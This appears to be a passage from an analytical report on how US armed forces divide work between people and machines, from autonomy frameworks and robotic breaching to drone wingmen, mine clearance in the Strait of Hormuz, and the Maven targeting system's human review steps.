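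The task force also objected that levels of autonomy direct attention to the computer rather than to how well the computer and its operator work together. Designers trying to reach the next level added functions that worked in expected conditions but failed in others, and the services then needed more staff to fill the gaps. The levels also increased commanders' fears of machines that nobody controls. The task force answered that there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", and that people supervise every system to some degree.

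These objections are strong against the ladder but weaker against Parasuraman and colleagues, who had graded each function separately twelve years earlier. Their table for the sentry post can show a high level of automation for the sensors and a low one for the soldier's decisions, but not how the division should change when it starts to rain.

### The Defense Science Board's framework

In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways before deciding who does what.

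The cognitive echelon view covers the different people who use the system. For a drone, these are the operator of the vehicle and its sensors, the section leader, and the mission commander. For the sentry post, they would be the soldier, a guard commander responsible for several posts, and the staff who coordinate the defence of the base. The task force found that most automation had gone to the lowest echelon. A designer taking this view might find that the guard commander needs more help than the soldier, for example in deciding where to send the only reaction force when three alarms go off at once.

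The timeline view covers the start, middle and end of a mission. Before the watch, software could suggest where to place the cameras so that no part of the track was hidden. On a clear night the sensors would do most of the detecting, but the soldier would take over when rain set them off or when a patrol was due back. At the end of the watch, the software could draft a log for the next soldier. According to the task force, designers had mostly automated the routine middle of missions, such as flying a planned route.

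The trade space view covers what a system may lose when a designer improves one part of it. There are five trades:

| Trade space | What the designer balances | What could go wrong at the post |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions against coping with surprises | Software tuned to people walking misses someone who crawls |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Software ignores movement at 2 a.m. because a patrol is due, but the patrol has changed its route |
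| Impact | Central against distributed control | One soldier watches ten posts from a central room and has nobody near enough to send |
| Perspectives | Close-up against wide view | The camera zooms in on one figure, and the soldier loses sight of three others |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | The soldier lowers the sensitivity to get a quiet night, and the next shift doesn't know |

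The framework divides the work of the sentry post differently depending on the weather, the hour and the echelon, and it produces a list of things to check. It gives the designer no rule for where to stop. The task force wrote that balancing the fitness trade would take "a formal measure of brittleness", a way to calculate how suddenly a system fails outside the conditions its designers expected, but it did not supply one. The framework was a draft for the department to refine. One of the task force's lists swaps the definitions of impact and perspectives given in its table.

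### Machines change the task

The Fitts list and the ten levels encourage designers to treat a task as a fixed set of parts, some of which they can move from a person to a machine. Parasuraman and colleagues kept the levels but warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with complex systems, went much further. They argued that no list of who does what could solve the problem, because automation changes how people work and gives them new, unplanned strengths and weaknesses. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines could get along together.

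The sentry post is an example of what they meant. A sentry who walks the track may notice that the dogs have stopped barking, may know some of the villagers, and is visible to anyone thinking of breaking in. A designer who lists the tasks as "detect, identify, decide, act" will leave these out, and the base will lose them when sensors replace the sentry. The soldier at the screen also gets new work, such as cleaning lenses, replacing batteries and learning that the software mistakes goats for people in the rain. That soldier can't leave the screen to check what the sensors find, so the base needs someone else to go.

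The department's experience with the Predator drone suggests that this extra work can be large. The 2005 roadmap had presented the Predator as a remedy for the fatigue of B-2 crews. Seven years later, the Defense Science Board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. Sorting through the extra video also required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of what the Predator collected reached soldiers on foot. The report gave no source for these figures.

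Part of the increase came from demand, so it can't all fairly be blamed on a bad division of work. Planners had expected 20 patrols for reconnaissance and finding targets, but commanders came to want 85, around the clock and with wider coverage. Still, the task force's explanation supports the objection. It held that a new capability encourages commanders to set more ambitious goals and use all the capacity they have gained. The savings from replacing sentries with sensors therefore depend partly on whether the base keeps the same perimeter or starts guarding a longer one.

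### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a design method called coactive design that starts from this objection. The designer breaks a job into the abilities it requires and asks, for each one, which team members could do it alone, which could do it with help, and which could give that help. The designer also works out what information each side needs about the other for the help to work. The soldier must be able to see what the software is doing, predict what it will do next, and change it, and the software needs comparable information about the soldier. These needs become requirements for the equipment.

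For the sentry post, the designer might decide that the software can detect most movement alone but needs help in rain, so the soldier would need to see when a camera has fogged up. The soldier would identify each figure, and the software would help by showing a short clip of it, its direction and whether anything similar had passed earlier that night. The soldier could help the software by labeling the goats and entering the time and route of the next patrol. Much as in the stage-by-stage table, the sensors would mostly watch and the soldier would mostly decide. But the equipment would be quite different, because a designer working from that table has no reason to give the soldier a way to correct the software.

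The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* also defines a team by interdependence, much as Kaushal and colleagues did with their feedback loop. It cites research by Johnson and others which found that the need for coordination grows as a machine becomes more capable. A planner hoping to use fewer people would expect the opposite. Better software at the post might require more communication with the soldier, at least until the soldier had learned when to trust it.

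The committee also reported five conditions that a NATO working group had set for meaningful control. The person must have freedom to choose, be able to affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation, and be able to predict the system's behaviour. These conditions are easier to test than a level of automation. For example, if the software calls the reaction force after 20 seconds and the soldier needs a minute to open and study the clip, the soldier does not have enough time to use their formal veto.

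This approach requires displays and controls that someone has to build and soldiers have to learn, and it depends on a working link between the person and the machine. The link at a sentry post may be a cable, but a drone over eastern Ukraine would have faced the jamming that Work described. The National Academies committee acknowledged that nobody had yet produced a model that quantified the importance of different features of a team. A designer can therefore list the ways the soldier and the software might help each other but can't calculate which are worth the effort.

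Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose view the committee reported, objects to calling a machine a teammate because he thinks it misleads users. He prefers terms like "supertools" that make it clear a person is in control. The committee answered that the armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, and that members of a team need not have equal authority. The dispute matters less for the sentry post than it sounds, because a good tool, like a good teammate, would let the soldier see what it was doing and correct it.

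### In defence of allocation by strengths

Those who still divide tasks by strengths can reasonably reply that interdependence design also begins with Fitts's question, because a designer can't work out who could help with a task without knowing how well each side does it. Two Marine Corps majors, Barton and Chuprevich (2022), combined the two ideas in their thesis, *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*. They warned that "simply bolting" AI onto a team of people will not ensure success, and that a team's structure and its members' behaviour can decide how well it performs. But they also wanted designers to use the machine's strengths to make up for human weaknesses.

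Some differences between people and machines are also too large for redesign to remove. A better display won't let a sailor sort sixty missiles in a few seconds, and pilots can't be trained to resist radiation. In such cases, comparing the strengths of people and machines quickly gives the right answer, and a longer analysis would mostly confirm it.

The task force unintentionally gives the most persuasive reply. One of its examples of badly placed responsibility was that people still took off and landed the Predator by hand, and it suggested that shifting the job to the aircraft could cut operating costs by about 30 per cent. It also wanted to replace the two soldiers who flew a small drone and watched its video with one part-time operator who looked after several drones. It proposed moving this work to machines because machines could do it, though it would presumably have said that the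 rest of the system needed checking too.

Landing is unusually well suited to being handed over to a machine. It is short and has a clear beginning and end, engineers can specify success exactly, and the machine needs little from the operator during it. Aiming a floodlight at a known point is similar, so a designer could safely hand it over based only on the strengths of people and machines. Identifying a stranger on the track depends on which patrols are out, what happened last night, and how the stranger responds to a challenge, so the designer should plan for the soldier and the software to do it together. Drones operated by one part-time soldier probably fall somewhere in between. The flying is easy to hand over, but the operator still has to make sense of several videos at once, like the one soldier watching ten posts.

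### What the department's texts offer a commander

The three Ds are a rough way to allocate tasks by strengths. They help a planner pick missions that suit a machine, but they don't show which parts of a mission a person should keep. In 2016 the Defense Science Board offered a longer list of conditions in which autonomy can be valuable: a need for rapid decisions, large or varied data, unreliable communications, complex coordination, danger, and long endurance. This list is better than the three Ds because it includes speed, but it still gives only reasons to use a machine. The sentry post meets at least two of the conditions, danger and endurance, but a commander couldn't decide from that whether the soldier or the software should call the reaction force.

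Ray and colleagues came closer to dividing the task itself. They reproduced a grid that sorts military tasks by whether they are manual or mental, and repetitive or unique, as a guide to how much a commander can trust a machine with them and how much supervision it needs. On this grid, watching the track is repetitive and identifying a stranger is closer to unique. But sentry duty is repetitive on most nights and unique on a few, and nobody knows in advance which nights those will be. The officers acknowledged that it is hard to decide which situations suit autonomous systems, because so many cases fall between the extremes. To help commanders decide, they wanted every joint headquarters to have a small cell of specialists in AI and autonomous systems.

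The 2012 framework remained in circulation for at least five years. The Autonomy Community of Interest (2015), which coordinated the department's research on autonomy, included the framework's three parts in a briefing to industry, and the group's leader, Schuette, presented them again in 2017 in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. These presentations are weak evidence that anyone used the framework to design a system. The task force wrote it mainly for programme managers and the officials who buy equipment, who can use it as a checklist, though it contains no numbers. The task force hoped the framework would also help commanders see what a particular system could do, but conceded that the trade-offs of adding autonomy to a mission were "not well understood".

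The appendix to the Air Force's doctrine note is the closest thing to a procedure for the people who use the equipment. By the time airmen consult it, the designers of an AI tool have already settled most of the division of work. The Defense Science Board found that designers had often done this without examining how it would affect the system's users. For weapons, the department's policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which rules out some divisions of work but gives no method for choosing among the rest.

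For a commander, "dull, dirty and dangerous" is still mostly a slogan. The commander of the base can't redesign the sentry post, but can choose how sensitive the alarms are, how many posts one soldier watches, how long a shift lasts, and when to send sentries back to the track. The slogan doesn't help with these choices. The commander would have to try different settings for a few weeks and send soldiers to sneak past the sensors at night. The task force found that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, units had little time or equipment for such exercises before deploying, and often first learned to use their autonomous systems in combat.

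## What work do soldiers, aircrews and sailors hand to uncrewed systems?

In an April 2026 exercise in Louisiana, a company of the 101st Airborne Division sent drones and ground robots to open a path through an enemy position before any riflemen went near it. The exercise gave its brigade some of the practice that the Defense Science Board had found missing before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The armed services have handed over such dangerous work at very different speeds. Bomb technicians have relied on robots for decades. The Army is still trying out robots for breaching, and the Air Force has ordered drones to accompany its fighters but has not chosen the software that will fly them.

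### Sending robots first

Army leaders want machines to take on the dangerous work of first contact, the moment when a unit and its enemy find each other, usually because one of them opens fire. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) reports the aim as "We should never again trade blood for first contact." *From Manned Breach to Robotic Maneuver* (Mashack, Walz and An) quotes a harsher version from Gen. James Rainey, a former head of Army Futures Command, "Shame on us if we make first contact in combat with a human again."

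Breaching is one of the most dangerous jobs. Defenders protect a position with mines, wire and ditches, then aim their machine guns and artillery at the routes an attacker is most likely to take. Engineers traditionally crawl up to the wire under that fire and push an explosive tube beneath it.

In Louisiana, Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told a company commander to make sure nobody was still defending the obstacle when the riflemen arrived. According to News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026), the company launched 25 small attack drones that soldiers had assembled from approved parts and 3D-printed components. The drones struck bunkers, machine-gun nests and coils of wire. Other systems attacked the enemy's jammers and electronic sensors or dropped smoke canisters to hide the approach. Two ground vehicles packed with C4 explosive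 then destroyed the remaining mines and wire before the riflemen arrived.

Soldiers seem to have made nearly all the decisions. Bell set the aim, the company commander chose the method, and soldiers operated at least one of the ground vehicles. Most of this would rank near the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, because the robots took over exposure to enemy fire but very little of the decision-making. Bell also left the last part of the fight to people, describing the drones as a "contact layer" that would leave the riflemen an unfair fight to finish.

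Bell said that every target had been struck, and that 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of C4 had cost less than three barrages from 155mm howitzers. The cost comparison is hard to check because a barrage has no fixed size, and Bell was judging his own brigade's performance. The ten drones beyond the original 25 may be the ones that laid smoke and attacked jammers. Bell's published remarks don't include the number of drones that crashed or lost their radio link on the way, which would be more useful.

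In an Army Research Laboratory study of September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future helicopter and small drones shared by the air and ground crews, against an opposing force controlled by people. According to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), the soldiers adapted quickly, and their own workload ratings stayed stable as the missions became more complex. These results are encouraging, but simulated vehicles don't break down the way real ones do, and 13 soldiers are far fewer than a brigade. A second study from the laboratory, on reconnaissance, listed communications and soldiers' trust in robots among the remaining research problems.

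Communications may be the harder problem. Ukraine has used ground robots in combat more than the United States has, and *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes an early assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which the Ukrainians sent dozens of ground vehicles and small attack drones. The ground vehicles had separate jobs, including surveillance, clearing mines and firing machine guns. But most Ukrainian ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by two retired American soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that Military Times summarised. A remotely driven robot that loses its signal in a breach stops where it is, possibly in the only lane the engineers have cleared.

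Rowland and Hester also argue that a brigade can't use robots in large numbers if a soldier has to control each one continuously. They expect soldiers to go from operating one machine to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole formations by giving them a mission. The Army's breaching programme is also moving toward less direct control. In July 2026 the Army picked four companies to build prototypes that can clear obstacles and minefields under fire and operate autonomously beyond the operator's line of sight. It plans an assessment in early 2027.

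People kept the decision to fire in at least one other test, Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, where a turret for use against enemy drones needed a person's authorisation to fire. Soldiers there also flew small drones alongside autonomous trucks, mine detectors and robots with breaching charges. Neither Project Sandhills nor Bell's exercise included an ordinary engineer company doing the same job for comparison. Mashack and colleagues described a plan for the Army Reserve to compare a normal combat engineer company with one equipped with robots at Exercise Northern Strike 2026 in Michigan. A fair test would have to count failures on both sides, including the robots that soldiers had to go out and recover.

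Fielding was still some way off in late 2026. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gave fiscal 2027 as the target for the first platoon of soldiers and robots. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also told the Army's buyers to field several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including combat vehicles, breaching systems and supply boats, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). He didn't say when the new command would open or who would lead it.

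### Apache crews and their drones

The pairing of Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones, Work's standard example of combat teaming, is much further along than robotic breaching. In the simplest arrangement, the helicopter's two-person crew only watches the drone's video. In a more advanced one, the crew also controls the drone's camera and flight path, while soldiers on the ground still launch and land it. The Apache can then hide behind a ridge while the drone's camera films the other side. The crew interprets the video and decides whether to attack and with which weapon.

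The drone takes the dangerous position in view of the enemy. It can also do the dull work, because a Gray Eagle can stay airborne for about a day and an Apache for only a few hours.

A Gray Eagle, however, needs a runway and its own ground unit, and it may be busy elsewhere when a helicopter crew wants it. The Army's newer idea is for the Apache to carry and launch small drones itself. On 26 February 2026, an AH-64E Apache launched an Altius 700 drone at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort* (Daniels, 2026) reports that the team went from a requirement to a working launch in less than six months, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The Army wants such drones to scout, to jam and to attack targets beyond the range of the helicopter's own weapons.

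Daniels, who managed the office that develops the Apache, described how quickly the team worked. He did not report how far the drone flew, whether it found anything or how much of the crew's attention it took. The demand on attention matters most for teaming, since a crew flying fast and close to the ground has little to spare. In the Army Research Laboratory's simulation, aircraft shared small drones with ground vehicles and the soldiers' workload stayed stable, but the aircraft was a planned future type and nobody was flying.

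In July 2026 the defence company Anduril proposed going further, with a robot wingman for Army helicopters. The aircraft would be an autonomous tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* (Novelly, 2026) describes the proposal as a sales pitch, made a few weeks after the company won an Air Force contract for a drone to fly with fighters.

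### Drones that fly with fighters

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that can carry extra sensors and missiles for a crewed fighter such as the F-35 and take risks that the fighter's pilot would otherwise face. Software flies the drone, so the pilot can give it tasks without steering it.

War games suggest which tasks aircrews might hand to drones. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) reports that players often used drones as decoys, jammers and "active emitters", which are aircraft with their radar switched on. Radar gives away the position of the aircraft using it, so a pilot can avoid transmitting and leave that to the drone, and the enemy will probably shoot at the drone. These jobs are dangerous because the drone does them well partly by attracting fire.

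The aircraft have progressed quickly. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* dates the first flight of General Atomics' FQ-42A to August 2025, about 15 months after the company received its development contract, and that of Anduril's FQ-44 to October 2025. In February 2026 the Air Force said it had installed government-owned autonomy software in both prototypes, and in June it ordered both types into production, four months ahead of schedule. In December *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the aircraft had launched an AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that American fighters use against other aircraft. In 2004 General Jumper did not expect uncrewed aircraft to take on fighters any time soon, and 22 years later they have still only reached test launches.

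The software is further behind. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reported that six companies may compete to supply it over six years, and that three, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, would start with two six-month rounds of head-to-head trials. The Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives pilots a useful combat capability. Because it owns the common architecture, it can replace one company's program with another's without replacing the aircraft.

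This is a sensible way to buy software, but the Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it will know how pilots will work with them. The airframe determines how far the drone can fly and what it can carry. The software will largely determine how much the pilot has to do, how many drones one pilot can manage, and what a drone does if it loses contact with the fighter. Paul Kaminski imagined a pilot directing drones with a few knobs, but that pilot would have been choosing between settings written by a programmer. Robert Work promised that people would always make decisions on lethal force, but a pilot can make those decisions only within the settings the software provides.

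When it announced the contracts, the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade, with a long-term goal of about 1,000. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the service now wanted at least 500 by 2032. If it had just over 150 at the end of 2030, it would have to acquire nearly 350 more in the following two years.

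The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *500 adet harp uçağı için seri üretime geçildi* put the Air Force's fiscal 2027 purchase request for uncrewed combat aircraft at $996.5 million and the planned price of each at about a third of an F-35's. That is still tens of millions of dollars, so a commander would hesitate to send one to draw fire, even though losing it would be far better than losing a pilot.

The Air Force has a second reason for buying these drones. Its chief of staff, Gen. Ken Wilsbach, said they would help to "generate mass", which means getting more aircraft and missiles into the air than the service has pilots and money for. A drone that carries extra missiles behind an F-35 isn't taking over a dangerous job from a pilot.

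### Bombs on land and mines at sea

Bomb disposal is a clear example of dangerous work that people were glad to hand over. A technician drives a small tracked robot up to the device by radio or cable and studies it through the robot's cameras. The robot's arm can move the device or place a charge beside it. American teams used thousands of these robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. The technician still works out what the device is and how to make it safe. The robot may tip over on rubble, or the jammers that protect a patrol from radio-triggered bombs may also block the robot's radio link. If the robot fails, someone may have to put on a heavy protective suit, walk up to the bomb and do the work by hand.

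Finding the bombs is a separate job. Ryseff pointed out that the easiest program to train would recognise badly hidden bombs, which soldiers can already see. He thought a program that found far fewer bombs would be more useful if soldiers would otherwise miss them.

The search takes much longer at sea, so mine clearance there is dull as well as dangerous. In mine hunting, sailors scan the seabed with sonar, check each suspicious object and destroy the mines one by one. In sweeping, they tow gear that imitates a ship's noise and magnetic field, so that mines explode behind the towing vessel. The Navy used to do much of this with crewed minesweepers. It now wants the littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, to stay at a distance and send an uncrewed boat. According to Naval News' *Unproven Littoral Combat Ships are replacing retired MCM ships in Bahrain*, the boat can carry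 either a sonar or sweeping gear.

The equipment has a poor record. The Navy declared the mine-clearing package ready for initial use in March 2023, before it had finished operational testing, according to *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a chapter by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E. The testers later judged the sweeping gear "not operationally suitable" because, Defense Daily reported, it was not reliable or available enough for sustained sweeping. Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) also reported a 2016 finding that a system helicopter crews use to destroy mines could not deal with most of the mines in the Navy's own threat scenarios.

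In June 2025 the Navy secretary nevertheless certified that these ships, together with the service's existing expeditionary mine-clearing teams, could replace the old minesweepers and minesweeping helicopters in the Middle East. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* records that the Navy did not operationally test the ship with its mine-clearing package that year.

War with Iran began in February 2026, and Iran threatened the Strait of Hormuz with mines. CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships on path* (2026) reported about a dozen mines in March, when the Pentagon also assigned Reaper drones to support the minesweepers. Two destroyers went through the strait on 11 April to prepare for the mine clearance, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Phillips's *US turns to drones after retiring minesweepers to reopen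 Strait of Hormuz* (2026) described the Navy as now dependent on uncrewed systems for clearing mines.

The Navy used robots mostly to search for mines when it cleared the Strait of Hormuz. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) draws on a Financial Times report to describe the four-month operation, which took place largely at night. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles with sonar searched the seabed for suspicious objects. Small teams of divers could then take inflatable boats out to a suspected mine, swim up to it and attach an explosive charge. Robotic craft could also destroy mines, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, told an audience that Navy divers, Navy SEALs and American air power had cleared the strait, the Jerusalem Post reported.

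On this account, machines did the dull part of the work, and people kept at least some of the most dangerous part. Secrecy may explain this just as well as unreliable equipment, since a few divers in a rubber boat at night are hard to see from the Iranian shore.

The operation seems to have succeeded. Binnie reported in *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes* that Cooper had announced on 28 August that the international shipping lanes were clear, and no American casualties were known. The International Maritime Organization had put the number of mines at about 80 in June, but the only confirmed sighting of a mine came from a Pakistani survey ship, and maritime authorities had not confirmed that any ship had struck one. Without counts of the mines destroyed and of those the robots found, nobody outside the Navy can calculate a success rate for either the robots or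 the divers.

The search may also never be finished. On 30 August, according to the US military, American forces struck rocket launchers on an Iranian island that were about to fire new mines into the strait. Someone has to survey the same lanes again after every such attempt. The need for repeated surveys is probably the best argument for uncrewed boats here, provided they keep working.

### Cheap drones in large numbers

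Colonel Bell gave two reasons for preferring drones in Louisiana. They spared engineers from crawling toward the wire, which is the familiar argument from danger, and they cost less than artillery. Cost was the weakest argument for drones in 2001, when planners were thinking of large spy planes. Cheap attack drones have changed that, because commanders now compare a drone's price with the price of a shell or the target.

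Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made this argument the centre of his policy. Military Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* (2025) reported that in July 2025 he complained that America's adversaries had produced millions of cheap drones, and ordered thousands of low-cost ones for American units. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to bring drones and robots into all the services faster. A small office is preparing the command under the name Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which a smaller English army with longbows beat French troops in heavy armour. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the office.

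Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November in which West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, set out the approved mission. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and to deliver lasting combat power "while winning the cost exchange". They also set these dates:

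- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service.
- 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

The command did not yet exist when Vincent reported on the memo on 2 December. Vincent wrote that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress. It adds that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited buying powers. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary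 can delegate the powers he already has.

Danger, dirt and dullness don't appear in the mission, although lasting combat power would presumably include some long, dull flights. The cost exchange compares only the value of the equipment each side loses. Suppose a small attack drone costs $1,000 and one in twenty gets through to destroy a vehicle worth $5 million. The attacker has spent $20,000, and would come out far ahead even if only one in a thousand got through. This calculation leaves out what the three Ds describe, which is the effect of a mission on the person who would otherwise carry it out.

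The two arguments sometimes support the same choice. A cheap ground robot that carries ammunition forward and brings a wounded soldier back saves money and spares the people who would have made the trip. The arguments may conflict in Bell's comparison of drones with artillery. A howitzer's crew fires from miles behind the front, while the operators of small drones often have to work much closer to the enemy. An army that replaces shells with drones may therefore put some soldiers in more danger, even if the engineers at the wire are safer.

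Mass is also an odd choice for a department that adopted the Third Offset, which was meant to avoid matching a rival's numbers. The project's leaders would probably answer that they aren't trying to match anyone drone for drone. In an October message to industry, reported in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, they said the United States could win by adapting faster than its adversaries, and counted its experienced sergeants among its advantages. Work made a similar point about people in 2015. Hegseth also said that no single type of drone wins wars. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), he said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

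Buying in bulk can conflict with adapting quickly, though. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, who warned that new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the army has finished buying it. A department that fills its warehouses in 2027 could find much of the stock useless by the time it fights. Ukraine avoids part of this problem by using up its drones almost as fast as it gets them, which a country at peace can't do. There is a similar warning in the project's name, since, as Vincent pointed out, France lost at Agincourt but went on to win the war.

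Large numbers of drones also need people to operate them, at least until the software improves. If each of Bell's 35 drones had needed its own operator at the same time, flying them would have occupied roughly a platoon. He probably needed fewer operators, because the drones had different jobs at different stages of the breach. Even so, Telle's order of 1 October directed Army personnel officials to add drone and robotics specialists to every unit that could use them. The price of a drone doesn't include these specialists' pay and training.

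## What staff, intelligence and cyber work is handed to software?

Drones need people to watch their video as well as people to operate them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the armed forces had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the video, and analysts never reviewed some of the footage. Satellites add to the workload. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

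When Clark defined dull missions in 2000, he meant flights too long for a pilot to physically endure. In command posts and offices, dull work now mostly means reading, sorting and drafting, and the department is giving it to software rather than uncrewed vehicles.

### From an image to a proposed target

In 2017 Robert Work signed the memo that created Project Maven to deal with the unwatched video, and he put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel on his Third Offset team, in charge. Cukor later said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, though this is his own estimate and he ran the project. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

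The Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of the project, does much more than tag video. The version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The steps below combine CSIS's account of the system with Probasco's (2024) account, in *Building the Tech Coalition*, of the version the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed in the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises.

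| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts satellite, drone, radar and signals data on one map | Choose which algorithms to run on the data |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Review the label and accept or reject it |
| Select | Passes accepted detections to the next user | Rule out unlawful or invalid targets and rank the rest |
| Match | Proposes and ranks aircraft or batteries by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compare the options and pick one |
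| Approve | Carries the request up the chain of command | Grant or refuse permission |
| Strike | Sends the order to the firing unit | Give the order and fire |
| Assess | Shows footage of the result and stores the damage report | Judge the damage |

A person acts at every step, so people are in the loop by the usual definition. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the software does most of the information gathering and analysis and some of the deciding, since ranking the options favours whichever comes first.

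The second row is the most delicate. An analyst who reviews the yellow boxes drawn by the software can delete one around a bus, but has little reason to study a launcher that the software failed to mark. In tests reported by 2024, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training data. CSIS thinks the system has improved dramatically since then. Soldiers also told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to fix it. They could do so because the corps rebuilt and tested the software with its makers every 90 days. A headquarters that only receives the finished program would have to notice the problem and then find someone to fix it.

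### How many people, and how fast

The best-known figure for Maven's savings comes from Probasco, who reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history. She based her report on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one exercise. She deliberately left out details because the system was still in use, so readers can't tell whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the time each took, or how often the cell was right. The exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, so a wrong decision would not have killed anyone.

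Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the system's development at the corps, has described a smaller reduction in staff. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying an investigation by The Economist, he said on a podcast that staffs could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, and that the system had improved since. Both claims can be true, because choosing targets is only one part of planning a war. But applying Probasco's ratio to a whole headquarters would leave it with a tenth of the staff that O'Callaghan's estimate implies.

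Army leaders also wanted more speed, and Probasco wrote that their goal was 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. In practice they would have less, because an analyst and a decision-maker both have to look at each target.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have since taken on work closer to decision-making. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition, but published no measurements. A former technology chief for Maven at the same agency told Manson that the models find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and help develop courses of action.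 Analysts can't check the software's interpretation of intentions by looking at the image again, because a photograph doesn't show them.

These gains also depend on which model is installed. Anthropic's Claude had supplied the language functions on the classified system. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A replacement model may be as good, but the department would need to test it, because speed and accuracy results for one model don't apply to another.

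### Maven in the war with Iran

On 11 March 2026 Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said of the war with Iran that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, quotes him in a later report but relies on the press for its claim that Maven was a key enabler of the campaign's pace. CSIS likewise cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the war through Maven.

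These accounts make it fairly certain that American staffs used the system in combat, but they give much less detail about how the work was divided. CSIS wrote that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That number also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within range, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war began. Nobody has published how many targets the software proposed, how many people rejected, or how long they spent on each.

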